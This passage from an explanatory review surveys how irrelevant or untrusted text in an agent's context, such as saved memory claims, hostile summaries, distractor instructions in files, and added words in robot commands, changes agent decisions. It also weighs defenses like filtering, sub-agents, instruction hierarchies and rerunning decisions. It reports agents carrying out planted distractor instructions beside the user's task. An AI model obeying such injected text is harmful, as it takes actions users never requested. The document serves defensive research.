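Mao and colleagues tried several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. A strong instruction not to save such claims cut the save rate under Hermes-Agent from 22.8% to 14.2%. It also cut the failure rate from 35.3% to 29.3%, about the level of runs with no saved claim. Saving fewer claims would account for only about 2 points of that 6-point drop in failures, so the instruction probably also made the agent more skeptical or its remaining notes more careful. Asking the agent to correct its notes worked about as well, even though three-quarters of the saved claims remained. Having the user retract the claim in conversation helped less.

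### Summaries that keep the hostility

Agents also summarize long conversations, and a summary can preserve the influence of a text after its recognizable features are gone. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini to simulate 200 pairs of online discussions. The discussions in each pair differed only in whether the first agent to reply was hostile or constructive. Later agents had neutral instructions and read a running summary and the message before theirs.

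A toxicity classifier scored every summary below 0.5, its threshold for toxic text. Summaries of the hostile discussions averaged 0.085, but the messages written after them averaged 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the constructive discussions. Part of this 0.140 gap came from agents also seeing the previous message, which could itself be hostile. When they saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097. The effect varies with the measure and the model. Averaged over all later messages in each discussion, the summary alone raised toxicity by only 0.012. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap that had been 0.140 was 0.015, even though agents also saw the previous message.

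The experiment shows that a filter can pass a summary that still affects what agents write. Rewriting the summaries that the filter flagged left a gap of 0.086, while removing or rewriting hostile messages before the agent summarized them reduced it to less than 0.001. Starting a new task in a separate context would therefore protect it from an earlier conversation only if the summary was not carried over. The experiment does not show hostility spreading to an unrelated task, however, because the later agents were still in the same discussion, where some change of tone may be appropriate.

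## Agents that read trusted and untrusted material together

An agent often works from a mixed-trust context, which contains material from sources that deserve different degrees of trust. The coding agent that changes the date format, for example, may read the developer's request, the company's server log, and posts by strangers on a public forum. Trust, meaning whether the agent should believe a text or obey instructions in it, is distinct from the text's relevance to the task.

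| | Bears on the date edit | Has no bearing |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted source | The source file that formats dates | The company's server log |
| Untrusted source | A forum post about a bug in the same date library | A web page about a different program |

If the edit depends on that bug, an agent that reads only trusted material will miss the forum post it needs and still read the unnecessary log.

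### A needed cue beside an irrelevant instruction

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, tested whether agents can tell relevant text from irrelevant text when they can't use trust to separate the two. They started with 89 command-line tasks and removed some necessary information from each request. They put this information back as a cue in a file or command output that the agent would normally read, next to a distractor, which was a harmless instruction unrelated to the task. They excluded six tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 could still solve without the cue.

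In one task, the agent must recover missing records from a database. The cue is that a log file is corrupted and there should be 11 records. The distractor is a request to save the operating system's kernel version in a file. Both appear in the same place, so the agent can't use their source to decide which to follow.

The researchers computed three scores. Cue utilization, $U$, is how often the agent solves a task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks it can solve with the full request. Distraction resistance, $R$, is how often it leaves the distractor alone after seeing it. Task alignment is their product:

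$$T = U \times R$$

An agent that obeys everything it reads gets a low $R$, and one that ignores everything gets a low $U$, so both get a low $T$. The table gives percentages for six of the ten models.

| Model | Original tasks solved | $U$ | $R$ | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 85 | 27 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 77 | 94 | 72 |
| GLM-5 | 53 | 66 | 38 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 75 | 12 | 9 |
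| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51 | 66 | 50 | 33 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31 | 72 | 52 | 37 |

GPT-5.5 solved the most tasks but carried out the distractor 73% of the time after seeing it. Agents often carried out the distractor and also finished the user's task, so a test that checks only the final result would miss the extra action. In the database task, Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the distractor on the grounds that it did not come from the user. But the model used the cue, which didn't come from the user either, so it can't have been judging by source alone.

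Distractors were harder to resist when they resembled the task. MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of generic distractors, 68% of those that matched the surrounding files and 50% of those written for the task. Two models also followed distractors 9 to 19 percentage points more often when a useful cue was placed beside them.

### Influence without an instruction

A filter for hidden instructions could find these distractors, because they are instructions. It would miss the made-up words and encyclopedia paragraphs that changed models' answers in earlier experiments, because those contain no instructions.

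A robot experiment shows how such text can misdirect an action. *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa* (Pugacheva, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2025) used simulators to test five vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written command into robot movements. In one run, the researchers added "On the sofa there's an apple" to a command to find a lid and move it to the black table. The added sentence contains no instruction, but the robot went to the sofa and then moved around the scene picking up the wrong objects.

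The researchers added either random text or text that resembled the commands in the models' training data. The table shows success rates in percent for four combinations of model and task set.

| Added text | LLARP, household tasks | OpenVLA, Goal tasks | π0, Goal tasks | MoDE, Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3 | 77.5 | 91.5 | 95.5 |
| One introductory word | 97.5 | 67.6 | 91.6 | 94.0 |
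| Random, 3–5 words | 90.8 | 43.5 | 77.9 | 91.8 |
| Random, 7–10 words | 60.7 | 18.9 | 44.8 | 80.3 |
| Description of an object | 89.8 | 30.4 | 68.8 | 87.5 |
| Command the robot can't carry out | 57.8 | 28.0 | 59.6 | 85.0 |
| Location of another object | 46.2 | 25.5 | 55.6 | 84.3 |

Pugacheva and colleagues report that random text can lower a model's performance by less than 10%, while command-like text of the same length can lower it by around 50%. Those figures fit LLARP but not every model. OpenVLA lost 34 points on the Goal tasks when given a few random words, and longer random text often hurt performance as much as command-like text did.

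A later check, *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), also found large differences between models. Adding two random words lowered the scores of two robot models by 36 and 69 points, while the scores of six others changed by at most 4.5. A small change doesn't always mean that a model distinguishes relevant words from irrelevant ones, because it may be ignoring the whole instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that one model did almost as well on a set of object-handling tasks when its instruction was blank.

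Robot models often learn from short, uniform commands, which may make them more fragile than a general language agent.

### Agents that use tools and screens

Lee and colleagues measured distraction in a simulated customer-service job, in which an agent talks to shoppers and uses tools to handle their orders. The table shows scores on the retail tasks with no distractor, a random document, an unrelated chat, or a distractor written for the task.

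| Model | None | Random document | Unrelated chat | Written for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 63.5 | 37.7 | 21.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.8 | 56.9 | 32.2 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.9 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 53.9 | 42.6 | 41.7 | 24.3 |

For three of these five models, the unrelated chat did far more damage than the random document, perhaps because the task is itself a conversation. All five models date from 2025.

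Lee and colleagues also gave models tools such as document search and a calculator, and had them plan in several steps. This improved scores when the context was clean but lowered them with every kind of distractor. They suggest that a conclusion influenced by a distractor carries over into later steps, where it can prompt further searches that bring in more irrelevant text.

A tool the agent doesn't need can also distract it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) compares answers to the same questions with and without access to a related but unnecessary tool. Some models correctly did not use the tool but declined to answer a question they could have answered without it. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised the answer rate by up to 45.6 points, but it also made models use the tool less when they needed it.

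Agents that operate a screen encounter pop-ups, recommendations and chat windows. *Caution for the Environment* (2024) sorts their actions into those that serve the user's goal, those that follow a distraction and those that do neither. According to a summary in *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), the 2024 study found that harmless distractions misled both general and specialized agents, and that better perception of the screen did not reliably help.

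Two broader benchmarks mix irrelevant text with other problems. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) reports that adding noise lowered the accuracy of tool-using agents by an average of 20.8%. *DuMateBench* (2026) added old versions, duplicates, conflicting values and corrupted content to agents' files. Five agents built on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, lost between 1.7 and 20.1 points, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the software around the model. DuMate, which shares the benchmark's name, lost the least. Conflicting and corrupted files can mislead an agent about the task itself, so these losses don't measure spillover alone.

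### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose irrelevant text turns a right decision into a wrong one at a share $q$ of an agent's consequential steps. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one such flip in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With an illustrative $q = 0.02$, this is 18% for 10 steps, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. Zhang and colleagues measured flips on single questions and left the study of how flips accumulate across an agent's steps to future work.

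If a check catches 80% of flips, the rate of uncaught flips falls to 0.4% per step, and the probability of at least one over 50 steps falls from 64% to 18%. A check made in the same context may catch fewer, because irrelevant text can also weaken the check.

Making each decision three times and taking the majority helps only if the errors are spread evenly across steps. If every step has the same 2% chance of a flip, the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time, and the chance of at least one flip in 50 steps drops from 64% to about 6%. But the 2% could be an average over 4% of steps that go wrong half the time and 96% that never do. A majority vote on those 4% is still wrong half the time, so the 50-step chance stays at 64%. Zhang and colleagues found changes concentrated on a small share of questions, which is closer to the second case.

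Flips may also cluster in certain tasks. If half of all tasks have a 4% flip rate per step and the other half have none, the average is still 2%, but only about 43% of 50-step tasks contain a flip. Clustering therefore lowers the share of tasks with a flip and raises the average number of flips in those tasks.

One error can also make others more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. Each turn, they named a word and the model added its number to a running total. They graded each addition against the model's own previous total, so an old mistake did not count twice. Even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

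The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of wrong totals. Only the latest total matters for the next addition, so the older ones are irrelevant context. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history had no errors, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models were also affected, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. This effect doesn't change the probability of a first flip, but it makes the first flip more harmful.

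Agents also vary when nothing in the context changes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. They measured outcome consistency as

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$. A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five contributes only 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and two years of new releases had improved overall reliability only slightly. Rabanser and colleagues did not add irrelevant text, so this is the background variation that a test of spillover has to exceed.

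### Filtering or rewriting the context

Training on distractors, masking attention heads and capping activations all require access to the model's weights. Developers without that access can still control what goes into the model's context.

System 2 Attention, which Jason Weston and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar proposed in 2023, is an early method for removing irrelevant material from a model's context. The model first rewrites the context without the irrelevant parts, then answers in a second call that contains only the rewritten version, so it can't attend to the removed text. The method requires an extra call, and the first call may remove something important.

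Pugacheva and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as a similar filter for robots, extracting the command from the surrounding text. The filter raised LLARP's success rate from 46.2% to 98.3% when the distracting text described another object's location, and from 57.8% to 94.9% when it contained impossible commands. But the filter's prompt included examples of three of the six kinds of text it had to remove. When the prompt included only examples of random text, the filter did poorly on text that resembled a command, so it may not handle unfamiliar distractions as well.

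The filter sometimes deleted useful details. In a command to fetch a mug from the right counter, for example, the mug's location can look like background information. The filter removed potentially useful information from 5% of the commands that people had rephrased.

Filtering is harder when the evidence an agent needs is in its surroundings rather than in the request. Mavali and colleagues tested six prompt-injection defenses. One, SIC, cut the share of runs in which GPT-5.4 mini carried out the distractor from 65% to 3%, but the share of tasks the model solved fell from 36% to 1% because the filter also removed the evidence it needed. Task Shield did much better on that model, which carried out the distractor in 7% of runs and solved 33% of tasks, but not on the other two models tested. These defenses look for suspicious instructions, so a filter designed to judge relevance might do better.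 A developer can also store the removed text where the agent can retrieve it, which limits the harm when the filter removes something useful.

### Separate contexts for separate tasks

A developer can start each task in a fresh context or pass it to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own context. The date edit would then begin with the request and the source file, without the server log or the complaint about the landlord. If the new context contains everything the task needs, the benefit should be close to the spillover that a paired comparison measures, because the agent works without the irrelevant text, as in the comparison's control runs.

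The same separation can improve checking, because an auditor with its own context does not have to read the text that misled the first agent. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) notes that existing agent software already uses sub-agents to do or review work in isolated contexts, and proposes an independent audit of every change to the record of a task's progress.

Evidence gets lost when an agent hands a task to a sub-agent. If the developer said an hour ago that exported files must keep the old date format, a sub-agent that receives only the latest request will break the exports. Separate contexts also use extra tokens when several sub-agents read the same files, and they remove any caution that an agent gained from earlier ordinary tasks.

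### Summaries

Compaction replaces a long history with a summary, which shortens the context and removes raw logs. But the model that writes the summary still reads all the irrelevant text and may pass some of its influence into what it writes.

In the simulated discussions of Wang and colleagues, removing hostile messages before summarizing worked much better than cleaning the finished summary. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, filtering the agents' output cut the toxicity of the last message from 0.121 to 0.020 but barely changed the gap in toxicity after clean-looking summaries, which went from 0.015 to 0.014. Controls on both the transcript and the memory reduced that gap to 0.001. The gap was small in this model from the start, and hostility is only one kind of influence. Still, it makes sense to delete the output of finished tasks from an agent's logs before summarizing the rest.

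A summary tends to lose exact details, such as an error message, a file path or the reason an earlier attempt failed. Keeping the full record outside the context lets the agent look these up, but only if the summary mentions that they exist.

### Roles and instruction hierarchies

Chat formats label text as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described training a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, favoring higher-ranked sources when instructions conflict. Developers can also mark text as untrusted. In tests by Liu and colleagues, this stopped Gemini from continuing a harmful pattern.

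Some systems enforce the separation in software. As Mavali and colleagues explain, CaMeL splits the agent into one part that plans from the user's request alone and another that processes whatever the tools return. This gives strong guarantees about how outside text can affect the agent's actions. However, someone has to specify the permitted actions in advance, which is impractical when the steps of a long task depend on what the agent finds along the way.

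These methods mainly address trust rather than relevance. A hierarchy determines which instruction prevails, but a server log contains no instructions to rank, and an irrelevant note in the system prompt has the highest rank. A strict hierarchy can also make an agent discard information it needs. For example, an agent that ignores every instruction in outside files will ignore the installation steps for a library it has to install.

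### Rerunning important decisions

Before an agent deletes a file or sends a payment, the software can run a paired comparison by having the model decide again with the irrelevant text removed. The agent proceeds if the two decisions match. Otherwise, the software can collect more answers or refer the decision to a person.

Rerunning decisions adds a moderate amount of computation if few steps need it. For example, rerunning 5 decisions in a 50-step task adds about 10% to the number of calls. But a disagreement between the two answers doesn't show which one is right, since irrelevant text sometimes improves an answer. It also doesn't prove that the text had an effect. If a model is right 90% of the time in both contexts, one answer will be right and the other wrong in 18% of comparisons by chance.

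The software also needs a rule for what to remove before the rerun. If it deletes a message that restricts payments to approved suppliers, the model may approve a payment that it correctly blocked in the original run. Removing text by category, such as tool output from finished tasks, is more predictable than asking the model what looks irrelevant, but it can still remove something the decision depends on. So when the two runs disagree, the software should never override a restriction automatically.

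### Testing a deployed agent

A developer can adapt the paired comparison to a real agent as follows:

1. Record real sessions and mark the decisions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting, paying, publishing, changing permissions and writing to memory.
2. Save the full context at each decision, along with the model version and settings. Log the tool the agent calls and the values it passes, because a change in wording alone may not matter.
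3. Keep the request and the necessary evidence fixed, and swap the rest. Use no extra text, neutral text of the same length and format, the session's own leftover material, and material from another session.
4. Add distractors that are on topic but settle nothing. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) uses a related article without the decisive evidence, and a similar customer order that turned out to be harmless.
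5. Remove the necessary evidence in one version. If the decision stays the same, the agent may not be using that evidence at all.
6. Run complete tasks in a sandbox, with and without the irrelevant text, to see how errors accumulate.

Twenty runs per context are enough for a first screening. To detect a fall in accuracy from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each context needs roughly

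$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs. A fall from 95% to 45% takes about 10 runs, while a fall from 95% to 85% takes about 140. The developer should then retest the worst decisions with new runs, and report INS and WTD beside the average.

The error threshold for each decision should depend on how often the whole task may fail. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of at least one wrong decision in 50 independent ones, each can go wrong only about 0.1% of the time. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 runs without an error. If only 5 decisions can do lasting harm, the limit rises to about 1%, and 300 error-free runs are enough. Making most actions reversible may therefore take less work than testing them all.

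Rabanser and colleagues recommend setting minimum reliability levels before an agent leaves the sandbox, with stricter ones for agents that act without human approval. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful when a person reviews its work but unacceptable when no one does. They also recommend repeating tests over time, because the databases, formats and tools that an agent depends on change.
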